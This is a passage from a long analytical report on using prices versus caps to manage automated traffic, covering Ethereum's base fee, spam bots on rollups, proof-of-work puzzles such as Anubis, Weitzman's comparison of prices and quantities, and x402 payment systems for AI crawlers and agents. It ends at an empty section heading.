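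Even with a cap on each user, the total load can exceed what the system can handle. A thousand users limited to 40 requests a second each could together send 40,000 a second. If the system can handle only 10,000, the operator must either lower the cap to ten, which leaves capacity idle when few users are active, or risk overload when many are busy at once. A price that rises with the total load avoids this choice.

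### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many independent computers check and store. It adds a new block of transactions about every 12 seconds. Ethereum measures the computing work each transaction uses in units called gas. Each block has a target amount of gas and a maximum of twice that target.

Since 2021 Ethereum has charged a base fee for each unit of gas and recalculated it after every block:

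next fee = current fee × (1 + (gas used − target) / (8 × target))

A block that exactly meets the target leaves the fee unchanged. A full block uses twice the target and raises the fee by 12.5%. An empty block lowers it by 12.5%. Ten full blocks in a row multiply the fee by 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.25, in two minutes. Forty full blocks, which take eight minutes, multiply it by more than a hundred.

Users state the most they are willing to pay, so the least valuable transactions drop out as the fee rises. A program can look up the fee before it sends a transaction, and the fee can change by at most 12.5% in the next block.

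Under the rule, the network's designers choose a target for gas use, and the fee moves until users want roughly that much, so no one has to estimate how much a transaction burdens others. Over an hour, this works much like a cap on total use, with the space going to users willing to pay the fee. Within a single block, the fee is fixed and use can vary up to the hard maximum.

However, the fee keeps falling as long as use stays below the target. On a network with plenty of spare capacity, it can approach zero, even though every computer on the network still has to process and store each transaction.

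### Bots on low-fee networks

That happened on several rollups, which are networks that save money by processing transactions separately and recording the results on Ethereum. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) found that bots used more than half the gas on some of them while paying less than 10% of the fees. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from placing transactions at the right point in a block.

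These bots look for an asset priced differently in two trading pools. Rollups generally keep pending transactions private to protect users from others trading ahead of them. A bot therefore can't see an opportunity until the block is complete, and by then a rival has probably taken it. So the bot sends transactions without knowing whether an opportunity exists. Each transaction checks the prices when it runs, trades if there is a profit and otherwise does nothing.

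In one successful trade on Base, a large rollup, a bot made 12 cents and paid 2 cents in fees. It made about 350 failed attempts for every success. If that trade was typical, the remaining 10 cents had to cover the failures, so each could cost no more than about 0.03 cents. If each attempt cost 0.1 cents, the bot would lose about 25 cents for every success, while a person making a few transactions a day would hardly notice the charge.

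Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base raised its throughput from 15 million to about 26 million gas a second. Throughput excluding spam bots stayed at around 12 million, so the bots took almost all the new capacity. Two operators produced more than 80% of the bots' traffic. Flashbots counted a transaction as spam if it checked prices at least four times and transferred no tokens, so a bot could avoid being counted by transferring a token. Flashbots recommends auctioning these trading opportunities as the solution, and it also develops such auctions.

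If a higher fee drives some bots away, those that remain will succeed more often. Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, model where this process ends. In a simplified version, each block contains one opportunity worth *v*, and bots place *n* attempts at random points in the block, each costing *f*. The first attempt after the opportunity appears wins it. The chance that at least one attempt comes after it is *n*/(*n* + 1), so each attempt earns *v*/(*n* + 1) on average. Bots keep adding attempts until that equals the fee, which gives:

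*n* = *v*/*f* − 1

When an opportunity is worth 12 cents, bots make 399 attempts at a fee of 0.03 cents each, 119 at 0.1 cents and 11 at one cent. In each case they spend nearly all of the 12 cents on fees, so a higher minimum fee removes most of the load without bringing in more money from the bots.

Base reduced its gas target in 2025 and then introduced a minimum gas price, which allows a rough comparison of a cap and a price. The prices below are in gwei, or billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency.

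| Change on Base | Days compared on each side | Bots' gas | Other users' gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target cut from 70 million to 50 million, June 18, 2025 | 30 | −34% | −24% |
| Minimum price of 0.0002, December 5, 2025 | 13 | −40% | +9% |
| Raised to 0.0005, December 18, 2025 | 36 | −55% | +19% |
| Raised to 0.001, January 23, 2026 | 11 | +104% | −6% |
| Raised to 0.002, February 3, 2026 | 17 | +48% | −6% |
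| Raised to 0.005, February 20, 2026 | 9 | −20% | −3% |

The lower target cut everyone's use, while the early minimum prices coincided with a fall in bot traffic alone. Over the whole period of minimum prices, the bots' share of gas fell from 27% to around 10%. But these are before-and-after comparisons, with no unaffected network as a control. The 36 days before the December 18 increase include 13 days when the first minimum price already applied, so part of the 55% fall reflects that earlier step. Wang and colleagues suggest that volatile crypto prices may have created more opportunities for bots in early 2026, which would explain the two increases in bot activity.

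The rollup Arbitrum doubled its minimum gas price in January 2026. Over the next 90 days, bots used 23% less gas than in the previous 90, but other users also used 16% less. If bots had been paying the minimum price, the simple formula would predict that their gas use would fall by about half.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Category Labs, a company that works on the Monad blockchain, summarizes the same research in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, which puts the bots' share of gas on Base and Arbitrum at around a quarter in 2025. Flashbots calls the bots' trading the main limit on the growth of blockchains. But Wang and colleagues predict that the bots' share will level off if demand and capacity grow together, and in Flashbots' own data, other users' throughput rises again after February 2025.

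Services outside the networks also bore some of the cost. Etherscan and others that make blockchain data searchable said they would end free API access for Base because of its transaction volume. Fees paid to Base don't cover these services' expenses.

AI agents could create the same problem on any system where an attempt is nearly free and a rare success is valuable. An agent might check a popular restaurant for cancellations every second, or send hundreds of doubtful bug reports in the hope of one reward. If the operator only adds capacity, more of these attempts become worthwhile and may fill much of the new capacity. A small charge per attempt should deter such agents more than it deters people, whose requests are usually worth far more than the charge.

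The operator can also remove the reason for guessing. Flashbots proposes letting bots examine pending transactions inside secure hardware and then bid for a place in the block. The hardware would stop bots from leaking information about the transactions or jumping ahead of them. More simply, a restaurant could notify waiting agents when a table becomes free. They might then all try to book it at once, but one burst of requests is easier to handle than constant checking.

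### Paying with computing time

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should have to complete a calculation before sending each email. This would be a negligible burden for someone sending a few messages but a large one for someone sending millions. Adam Back independently invented a similar system, Hashcash, in 1997. Such schemes are called proof of work.

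Hashcash uses a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of bits. The sender combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, then keeps changing the number until the hash starts with enough zero bits. *NGCaptcha* (2025) describes a version for web browsers, in which the server supplies a random value and the required number of zero bits, *d*.

If a puzzle requires d zero bits, each attempt has a 1 in 2ᵈ chance of success, so a solution takes 2ᵈ attempts on average. With 20 zero bits, that is about a million attempts, and each additional bit doubles that number. The server checks the answer with one calculation. Including the address and time in an email puzzle prevents a spammer from reusing one solution for many recipients or stockpiling solutions long in advance.

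A server can require a stranger to solve a puzzle without needing an account or a payment system. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes using puzzles against attacks that exhaust a server's connections. The server reserves resources for a visitor only after checking the solution. The operator can put a one-cent fee towards another server, but receives no money from a puzzle that uses one cent's worth of the user's electricity.

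### The calculation against email puzzles

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard an email puzzle would have to be to cut spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email without stopping ordinary people from sending email. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists.

One calculation assumes a spammer who buys computers that each cost up to $1 a day to run. Spammers were charging advertisers about 0.005 cents a message but had once charged 0.1 cents, and sellers of high-margin products could afford that price again. At 0.1 cents, a computer sending 2,000 messages a day would earn $2, leaving the spammer at least $1 after costs. To keep each computer below 2,000 messages a day, each puzzle would have to take more than 43.2 seconds (86,400 seconds in a day ÷ 2,000).

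A puzzle hard enough to limit spammers to 2,000 messages would limit some ordinary users to far fewer, because spammers would choose fast computers while ordinary users would keep the ones they had. Even with puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less than processor speed, the fastest machines were about four times as fast as the slowest. An ordinary user with a slow computer could therefore send only about 500 messages, roughly eight times the average of 60.

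Spammers could also hijack other people's computers. If they controlled a million, keeping spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a puzzle that takes 346 seconds, which would limit each computer to 250 messages a day. An average user's computer would then spend almost six hours a day solving puzzles.

Among about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56% sent more than four times the average number of emails in a day and 0.62% sent more than eight times. People tend to send messages in bursts after turning on their computers, so the equivalent hourly limits would have inconvenienced between 5% and 13% of customers.

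Back objected that senders might have to solve a puzzle only when first contacting someone. Laurie replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that this might change the numbers but would make the system much more complicated. Jean Camp and Debin Liu later proposed combining puzzles with reputations, so that computers with a good record would have less work to do. Spammers can avoid the work by having hijacked computers solve the puzzles, and CircleID reports that Dwork herself agreed that this had made the original scheme unusable.

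### Anubis and AI crawlers

Websites have revived computational puzzles to keep out AI crawlers. Anubis, a free program, requires a visitor's browser to solve a hash puzzle before it can reach the site. According to *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, a post by the program's creator, the most common AI crawlers can't solve the puzzle because they can't run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Anubis lets in a crawler that does solve it, on the ground that such a crawler works much like a browser.

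Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested this on purpose-built websites. Anubis blocked all three simple crawlers, which fetched pages without a browser. It admitted all three tools that control a real browser and all six AI agents in every configuration tested. Adding a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from computers, stopped three of the six agents. OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome (when using Sonnet 4.5) and ChatGPT Agent passed the combined defences.

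Anubis thus worked mainly as a test of whether a visitor had a browser. The simple crawlers failed because they couldn't run the puzzle, and Fayolle and colleagues add that the crawlers' default names probably also identified them as crawlers. Each agent visited only a few pages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the computation required by the puzzles would discourage an agent from copying a whole site.

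That cost is probably small. Suppose a puzzle takes one second of processor time, and a rented processor costs five cents an hour. Solving a separate puzzle for each of a million pages would take 278 hours of processor time and cost about $14. Anubis lets a visitor reuse a solution for a while, so a crawler that needed a new solution only every 1,000 pages would pay about 1.4 cents for the same million pages. Even without reuse, raising the cost to $1,000 would require a 72-second puzzle, which few human visitors would wait for.

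Experience outside the laboratory suggests that the benefit can be temporary. *What is Anubis firewall*, by Scrappey, a company that sells web-scraping services, reports that the code-hosting site Codeberg used Anubis to block most scraping for several months. In August 2025 Codeberg said that many AI crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles. Scrappey adds that a crawler can use a specialised program to solve them much faster than a visitor's browser can, so ordinary visitors may spend more computing time on each puzzle than the crawlers do.

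Anubis shuts out visitors who use text-only browsers, have old browsers they can't update, or have turned off JavaScript or cookies. In *Anubis*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy describes losing his usual access to two websites that host the Linux operating system's source code and mailing lists. Fayolle and colleagues confirmed that people with current versions of Chrome and Firefox could get through, but did not report how long it took. The wait depends heavily on the device. Laurie and Clayton gave the example of a puzzle that took ten seconds on a fast desktop computer of 2004 and an hour or more on a handheld organiser.

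For now, Anubis can protect a small site from the simplest crawlers at little cost. A puzzle hard enough to make bulk copying expensive would run into the problem Laurie and Clayton found with email, because the crawler's owner can afford far more computing than most visitors can.

### When a price beats a cap

Operators that can identify and bill their users still have to choose between a price and a cap. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that with perfect information the choice makes no difference, because every price has a cap that produces the same result. The two differ when the operator must set one before it knows how much users value their requests.

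Weitzman's formula concerns the supply of something desirable, such as clean air. For a shared computer system, let *q* be the number of requests that users hold back, in millions an hour. *B*(*q*) is the benefit to everyone else of the lighter load, and *C*(*q*) is the value that users lose by holding back. The advantage of a price over a cap is:

Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)

- Δ is the expected advantage of the price, here in dollars an hour. If it is negative, the cap is better.
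- σ² is the variance of the operator's error in estimating users' marginal cost, which is the value they lose by holding back one million more requests.
- *C*″ is the rate at which that marginal cost rises. It is positive because users give up their least valuable requests first.
- *B*″ is the rate at which the marginal benefit changes. It is negative because removing a million requests helps more when the system is overloaded than when it is nearly idle.

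If the marginal cost turns out to be *a* dollars higher than the operator expected, users still hold back the planned number under a cap, but hold back *a*/*C*″ million fewer under a price. This flexibility is worth *a*²/(2*C*″), but the extra load is increasingly harmful, which reduces the gain by −*B*″*a*²/(2*C*″²). Averaging the net gain over all possible errors gives the formula for Δ.

Suppose the operator's typical error is $20 per million requests, so σ² is 400, and *C*″ is 10. If the operator sets a price, the load will typically differ from the plan by 20 ÷ 10 = 2 million requests an hour.

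- **Plenty of spare capacity.** Harm rises slowly, and *B*″ is −2. Then Δ = 400 × (10 − 2) / (2 × 100) = 16, so the price is better by $16 an hour.
- **Close to overload.** Harm rises steeply, and *B*″ is −40. Then Δ = 400 × (10 − 40) / (2 × 100) = −60, so the cap is better by $60 an hour.

The flexibility is worth $20 an hour in both cases, but the unpredictable load costs $4 in one and $80 in the other. When harm rises steeply, two million extra requests add much more damage than two million fewer requests prevent. At the point where one more request could crash the system, harm rises so sharply that the case for a cap becomes overwhelming. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, where offering a price and waiting to see how many arrive could be disastrous.

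Prices work better when there are many independent users, because unexpected changes in their demand partly cancel out. If ten equally large users with unrelated errors shared the nearly overloaded system, the cost of the unpredictable load would fall from $80 to $8, and the price would be better than the cap by $12 an hour. But if ten deployers ran agents on the same AI model and the agents all responded to the same event, their demand could move together, and the cap would again be better.

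A cap also becomes more attractive relative to a price if users' demand and the harm from extra load rise at the same time. During a sudden rush, users value their requests most when the system is least able to handle them, so many of them will pay the announced price.

Weitzman notes that his comparison no longer applies if the operator can adjust its instructions continually and users respond at once. Ethereum comes closer to this than most systems because its fee changes every 12 seconds. It still needs a hard maximum for each block, since the fee can't respond to a surge within the block. Other operators could use a price to manage everyday variation in demand and a cap to protect the system from failure.

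The formula counts a dollar of value equally for every user, although a hospital's agent may have a more urgent need than a richer company's agent. Weitzman found in *Is the price system or rationing more effective* that prices are better than equal rations at getting a scarce good to those who need it most when needs vary widely or incomes are fairly equal. Equal rations can work better when needs are similar and incomes are very unequal.

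## Charging AI agents for each request

Many programs that visit a website have no account or credit card for the site to charge. Since 2025, several companies have introduced systems that return a price instead of the page and let the program pay for access.

### How a program pays for a page

Every response from a web server includes a three-digit status code, such as 404 for a page that doesn't exist. In the 1990s, the web's designers reserved code 402, "Payment Required", for future payment systems, but few sites used it. x402 is an open protocol, first written by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for stating a price in a 402 response and paying it.

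Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offers x402 payments to website owners. AWS's *How AI traffic monetization works* describes the process, which would go like this for an article priced at one cent:

1. The agent requests the article.
2. AWS returns a 402 response with the price, the payment networks it accepts, the address of the publisher's wallet and a time limit.
3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorization to transfer one cent, and the agent repeats its request with the authorization attached.
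4. AWS checks that the authorization is valid and that the wallet contains enough money.
5. AWS fetches the article from the publisher's server.
6. A payment company called a facilitator records the transfer on a blockchain.
7. AWS delivers the article with a receipt.

If the publisher's server returns an error at step 5, the agent pays nothing. Each authorization works only once. If the agent gave the payment an identifier and then loses its connection, it can retry for up to 15 minutes without paying twice.

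The agent usually pays in USDC, a stablecoin, or digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. Bank cards are too expensive for such small sums. The payment company Stripe charges a standard US rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), so a publisher would pay about 30 cents to collect one cent.

Stablecoin payments aren't free either, although the facilitator usually covers the blockchain's fee. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the fees for 136.7 million x402 payments at about $355,583, or 0.26 cents each. An API that charges 0.1 cents a call earns less than the payment costs to process, so that price works only while facilitators cover the difference.

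The alternative is to add up many small charges and collect them together. In *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, Allen, Whiteside and colleagues describe an early Cloudflare system that sends crawlers one bill at the end of each day. At Stripe's rate, collecting $100 for 10,000 one-cent pages would cost $3.20 as a single payment and about $3,000 as separate ones. But the seller has to trust the buyer until the end of the day, so it needs to know who the buyer is. With immediate payment, the buyer doesn't need an account.

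### Cloudflare's and AWS's products

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, so it can demand payment before a request reaches the site. AWS does the same for sites that use its delivery network.

| Product | Announced | What the buyer pays for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare pay per crawl | July 2025 | Each page a crawler fetches | Closed beta |
| AWS AI traffic monetization | June 2026 | Each request for a page, file or API | Available to AWS customers |
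| Cloudflare Monetization Gateway | July 2026 | Each request for a page, dataset, API or software tool | Closed beta |
| Cloudflare Pay Per Use | July 2026 | Each use of a publisher's content by an AI company | Beta |

Pay per crawl lets a website owner give each crawler free access, charge it or block it, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025). The website owner sets one price for the whole site but can exempt particular crawlers. Cloudflare bills the crawler's owner and passes the money on to the website owner.

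A crawler can include a maximum price in its request. If its maximum is two cents and the page costs one, it pays one cent and gets the page immediately. If its maximum is half a cent, it gets a 402 response with the price. To stop one crawler from running up another's bill, Cloudflare requires crawlers to register and sign their requests with a secret key. A crawler without a billing arrangement can't pay, so "charge" has the same effect on it as "block", except that the refusal includes a price.

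The Monetization Gateway extends charging to any program. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, Ridgely and Papper) gives examples of prices that depend on the work involved, such as a tenth of a cent per upload plus one cent per megabyte, or up to $2 to generate an image. A seller could also charge only callers who haven't logged in. Payments go directly to the seller's wallet.

In August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets for AI agents that buy from online sellers. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* explains that a person or company will be able to give each agent its own wallet, with an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum payment. An agent with a $10 allowance could try hundreds of API calls at a few cents each, and its deployer could lose no more than $10. Agents can optionally identify their owner to sellers.

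The gateway's closed beta began on September 30 for eligible buyers and sellers in the United States. Cloudflare said it planned to make the system widely available by early 2027, according to *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026). *Monetization Gateway beta* (Cloudflare, 2026) lists the search company Ceramic.ai, the investors' social network Stocktwits and one of Cloudflare's own services among the first sellers.

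AWS (2026) launched its version on June 15. Publishers can set different prices based on a visitor's identity and purpose, such as a low price for a verified search crawler and a higher one for a crawler collecting training data. AWS charges nothing beyond its standard fees, and Coinbase is the facilitator.

### How much agents have paid

There are no public figures for how many crawlers pay these charges or how much they pay. WotWP's *Can you charge AI bots for reading your site?* (2026) found that pay per crawl was still in closed beta in early December, with no published prices or earnings. Allen and colleagues reported in 2025 that sites on Cloudflare were sending more than a billion 402 responses a day. They didn't report how many of these led to a payment, or whether the crawlers that didn't pay went away, tried again or came back under a different name.

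x402 payments are easier to study because they appear on public blockchains. Ling and colleagues examined those made on Base, the main network for x402, between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. That is about 490,000 payments a day, or one for every 2,000 or so of the 402 responses that Cloudflare was reporting. The comparison is loose, since pay per crawl bills don't appear on the blockchain and many x402 sellers don't use Cloudflare.

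A high number of payments is weak evidence of genuine trade, because a seller can pay itself millions of times while the facilitator covers the fees. An honest agent using a fixed-price API can also pay identical sums at regular intervals, so usual signs of fake trading such as this pattern don't help much here. Ling and colleagues therefore traced where the money went.

| Destination of the payment | Share of payments |
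|---|---|
| The payer's own wallet, or a closed group of wallets | 21.2% |
| Another wallet in a group linked to the payer | 63.8% |
| A wallet with no known link to the payer | 15.0% |

The middle group may include companies that legitimately manage wallets for many customers, so some of its payments may be genuine. The payments in the first row made up 54% of the total value, which leaves at most $20.3 million of genuine spending. Only $187,861 is known to have reached a service that the researchers could name, so the true figure is somewhere between those two amounts.

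Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services had 25,163 listings for Base, but these directed payments to only 811 different recipients, of which just 249 had ever earned at least $10. When the researchers contacted the 910 computers behind the listings, about half returned a working request for payment.

These figures end eight days after AWS launched its product and before Cloudflare's gateway opened, so demand may have grown since. But they are a good reason to distrust claims about agents' spending that are based on the number of payments.

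### What automated traffic costs a site

Bots accounted for about 35% of page views on Wikimedia's sites in 2025 but 65% of its most expensive traffic. A bot's page view was therefore about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be among the most expensive.

Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported in 2024 that a faulty AI crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, costing it more than $5,000. That is a large bill for a small organisation, but it works out to about seven cents a gigabyte, or less than a thousandth of a cent for a 100-kilobyte page. Pages that need a database search cost more, but the bandwidth for a simple page costs far less than an x402 payment. A site that wants to recover only its bandwidth costs would do better with a monthly bill or a rate limit.

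Much of the traffic is also useless. More than half of the requests from crawlers that Cloudflare considers legitimate are for pages that haven't changed since the last visit, according to PPC Land. A price per page gives a crawler's owner a reason to avoid these requests. If a crawler checks a million pages a day at half a cent each and only 10,000 have changed, its owner pays $5,000 a day, of which only $50 is for pages that have changed.

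The site could instead tell the crawler which pages have changed. Cloudflare's chief executive says OpenAI already pays for such hints (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). In the example above, a list of changes would be worth up to $4,950 a day to the crawler's owner, and the site would have 990,000 fewer requests to answer.

### A price to raise money or to reduce traffic

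The best price per request depends on the site owner's goal. Suppose crawlers would make a million page requests a day if requests were free, each request costs the site 0.01 cents, and the values of these requests to crawlers are spread evenly between zero and two cents.

| Price per page | Requests a day | Revenue a day | Cost to the site a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1,000,000 | $0 | $100.00 |
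| 0.01 cents | 995,000 | $99.50 | $99.50 |
| 1 cent | 500,000 | $5,000 | $50.00 |

A corrective charge of 0.01 cents stops only the 5,000 requests that were worth less to the crawler than they cost the site. A charge of one cent brings in the most profit, but it also stops another 495,000 requests that were worth more than they cost. A site that wants no crawlers could charge more than two cents, but it would earn nothing.

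Publishers justify the higher price by saying that serving a page is the cheapest part of their work. An article may take a journalist a week to write and cost almost nothing to send to one more reader, so a charge that covers only the sending can't pay for the writing. Advertising and subscriptions used to pay for it, but both depend on people visiting the site. PPC Land cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study of 900 US adults, who clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that displayed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of the searches that displayed one. Google disputed the study's methods, and summaries may appear for different kinds of question, so they may not explain the whole difference.

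Large publishers can negotiate licences with AI companies, but small ones have little chance of getting a meeting. Cloudflare designed pay per crawl partly so that small publishers could charge without negotiating. Retailers and travel companies face the same problem with AI companies copying their sites, according to Semafor's *Cloudflare puts prices on AI scraping* (2026).

Charging per crawl may not bring publishers much money, because an AI company can pay once and keep a copy. If it pays one cent for an article and uses it in 10,000 answers, the publisher gets a ten-thousandth of a cent per answer. A higher price gives the company more reason to store pages and fetch them less often, which reduces the load on the site but limits the publisher's income.

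Cloudflare has responded with a system, described in *Pay Per Use* (2026), in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher. At a tenth of a cent per answer, the same article would earn $10. But the AI companies count the uses themselves and have an interest in reporting fewer. The system also does nothing to reduce load, since a company whose crawler fetches a page every hour would owe nothing if it never used the content. A site that wants both income and less traffic may need to charge for uses and limit requests separately.

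### One price for a crawler and a shopper

Suppose an online shop charges half a cent per page. A data broker wants to copy all ten million of the shop's pages and expects to earn $8,000 by reselling the information. Copying them would cost $50,000, so the broker gives up.

On the same day, an AI agent pays 20 cents to read 40 pages while helping someone choose a $600 washing machine. If its comparison saves the buyer $30, each page was worth 75 cents, while the broker expected to earn 0.08 cents from each. Any price between those two figures would stop the broker and let the agent continue, so the shop can choose a price that works without knowing much about its visitors.

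The shop might still prefer not to charge the shopping agent, since the agent could bring a sale. The shop could refund the 20 cents when the customer buys something, much like the free allowance in Duffel's search fee.

A price of half a cent per page wouldn't stop a rich AI company that valued each page at two cents. The company would pay $50,000 for material worth $200,000 to it. If the shop wants to keep its pages out of AI training, it should block the crawler instead, but blocking works only if the crawler identifies itself accurately.

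### Researchers, archives and small companies

A researcher studying whether shops charge some customers more than others might need the same ten million pages as the data broker, and would face the same $50,000 bill. The study could benefit millions of shoppers but earn the researcher nothing. Per-request fees favour visitors who can make money from the pages, which is a poor measure of how useful their visits are to everyone else.

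Web archives have a similar problem because they have to revisit pages regularly. An archive that saved a million news pages every month at half a cent each would pay $60,000 a year, and most archives don't charge readers. If the archive stopped saving those pages, later readers might have no way to check what a site had published or quietly changed.

Small companies would also find it harder to compete. A new search engine that needed a billion pages would pay $5 million at half a cent each, while many sites would probably let Google in free because it sends them customers. Publishers using pay per crawl can exempt researchers, archives and new companies, but they have to learn about each crawler first. A shared list of non-profit crawlers that publishers could exempt with one setting would remove most of that work.

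Supporters of an open web can reasonably object that people shouldn't have to pay for a free page just because a program reads it for them. Some people rely on programs to read pages aloud, translate them or fill in forms. A site that charges every automated visitor may charge these people for what others get free.

Publishers could answer that the realistic alternative to charging crawlers is often blocking them. If a site would otherwise block all unknown crawlers, a researcher who can buy 2,000 pages for $10 is better off than before. This is a good argument for charging visitors that a site already turns away, but not for charging those it used to admit. A site could use the Monetization Gateway to charge either group.

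Site owners may keep much of the web free out of self-interest. *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You* (Manic, 2026) points out that charging affects whether a site appears in AI answers. WotWP therefore advises most small businesses to let crawlers in for free, since a plumber, for example, wants an AI assistant to recommend her. The sites most likely to charge are those that sell information, and researchers and archives often need those sites.

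### Free access to APIs

Many API providers let newcomers try the service with a limited number of free requests. Lane (2026) predicts in *Agentic Pricing* that these free tiers will be the next thing to disappear because of AI agents. If a provider gives each new account 1,000 free calls, a deployer whose 50 agents each open an account gets 50,000. Papper similarly argues that free trials are hard to offer when one person can control dozens of agents with no stable identity.

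A provider could limit free calls to one allowance per person or company, but it would then have to check who owns each agent. It could instead charge everyone from the first call. At a tenth of a cent per call, a student who made 500 test calls would pay only 50 cents, but would need a wallet containing stablecoins, where an email address used to be enough. Needing a wallet could shut out more beginners than the price does, especially in countries that the wallet companies don't serve.

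Reddit's 2023 API charges show how a fee meant partly for AI companies can affect others. The discussion site began charging heavy users $0.24 per 1,000 API requests, and its chief executive said Reddit shouldn't give valuable data to the largest companies for free. Christian Selig ran Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit on a phone. He calculated that Apollo's seven billion requests a month would cost about $20 million a year, and he closed the app. Reddit kept a free tier for light use and exempted some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities, so the smallest developers survived. Apollo made too many requests for the free tier but earned far less than an AI company.

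### The companies that collect the tolls

A few companies could gain much influence over who can read the web. More than 20% of websites use Cloudflare, according to PPC Land. AWS claims that the infrastructure its new system covers powers roughly a quarter of the internet, according to The Block's *Coinbase, AWS enable publishers on CloudFront and WAF to charge AI agents* (2026). Coinbase wrote the x402 protocol and also runs the main catalogue of sellers, the facilitator that AWS uses and the Base network. Ling and colleagues found that one facilitator dominated on each of the two blockchains they studied.

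These companies also decide how to classify visitors. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) describes controls that let website owners set separate rules for search crawlers, AI agents and crawlers that collect training data. Under a policy due to begin on September 15, a crawler with several purposes gets the strictest rule that applies to any of them. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* explains that a publisher who blocks training would also block Google's main crawler, which gathers pages for both search and AI. This puts pressure on Google to use separate crawlers for the two, which many publishers want. But site owners who don't understand Cloudflare's setting could remove their sites from Google's search results by mistake.

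Cloudflare plans to offer wallets to buyers and payment systems to sellers, so it has an interest on both sides of each sale. It could favour agents that use its wallets, for example by giving them fewer security checks. There is no evidence that it has done so, and Papper says merchants will decide whether to give priority to agents that identify themselves.

Competition limits what these companies can charge publishers, who could move to a rival if Cloudflare took too large a share of the money. x402 is open, so a site can use it without Cloudflare or AWS, and Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base. AWS plans to add Stripe as another way to pay. Crawlers and agents have less protection, because they need particular pages and can't choose which company controls access to them. For example, if a newspaper uses Cloudflare and Cloudflare refuses to register a researcher, the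 researcher can't get the newspaper's articles through AWS instead.

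## Whether AI agents respond to prices

A price per request reduces traffic only if it affects whoever decides to send the requests. With an AI agent, the charge may pass from the operator to an account holder, then to a developer and finally to the model that chooses each request. Any of these steps can fail, so the price may not affect the model's choices.

### Where a charge gets lost

Suppose a search service charges one cent per query. If a software company pays that charge and sells its agent for a flat $50 a month, an extra query costs the customer nothing, so a customer who leaves the agent running overnight has no reason to stop it. The software company pays for every query, so it may cap each customer's use or redesign the agent.

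Pooled bills also weaken a charge. If ten teams share an account and split its bill equally, a team that cuts its spending on queries by $1,000 saves only $100. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler for groups of agents that share one API key, the code that identifies a paying account. The provider sees a single customer, so its invoice can't show which agent was wasteful.

Even a developer who knows the price may not pass it on to the model. A language model chooses its next action from the text it is given, so a price missing from that text can hardly affect the choice. Training does little to teach models about prices. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), a paper on reducing unnecessary tool calls, models learn when to call a tool (an outside program such as a search engine) and how to use the result, but not what the call costs. If training rewards only a correct final answer, another search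 is worth making whenever it might help.

The full cost of a call is also hard to see, because a search result stays in the text that the model processes again at every later step. If a result of 5,000 tokens (word fragments) arrives at the start of a 50-step task, the model processes about 250,000 tokens because of it. At $1 per million tokens, before any discount for repeated text, that costs 25 cents, far more than a one-cent search fee. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that eight leading models, most of them from 2025, couldn't reliably predict their own token costs before a coding task, though they showed some ability to pick out the expensive tasks.

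A trading firm has few of these problems, because its own programmers can make the algorithm account for message fees. The owner of an ordinary web crawler can similarly set a maximum price in Cloudflare's pay per crawl.

A developer can also build a price into an AI agent. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) tested a software-repair agent that decides when to consult a stronger model using a learned rule that accounts for the price of consulting. Raising the price setting from 0.10 to 0.50 cut consultations from 2.78 to 1.55 per task and the cost of the evaluation from $22.09 to $16.63. But the agent also solved fewer tasks, 29.3% instead of 48%, because the higher price removed useful consultations, much as a message fee can remove useful revisions. The researchers calculated all the rules from the same recorded runs, so they didn't test an agent retrained at each price.

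### Attributing costs to each agent

A company can split a pooled bill by giving each agent its own key or wallet. It can also send all requests through a gateway, a program that labels each request with the agent and task behind it, looks up the price and keeps a running total. Shared work may still be hard to bill. If one agent buys a report and five others use it, the company has to decide how to divide the cost.

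*HiveMind* also puts a program between the agents and the API they share, but mainly to schedule requests. The program treats slow responses as a sign of congestion, reduces the number of simultaneous requests, and decides when any agent on the shared key may retry. In the paper's seven test scenarios, uncoordinated agents wasted $6.55 a day at the prices of an expensive model.

Running totals help people find a wasteful agent, usually after it has spent the money. To influence the agent's next choice, the gateway must also show the model the price and its remaining budget, or refuse requests that cost too much.

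### A penny for a page

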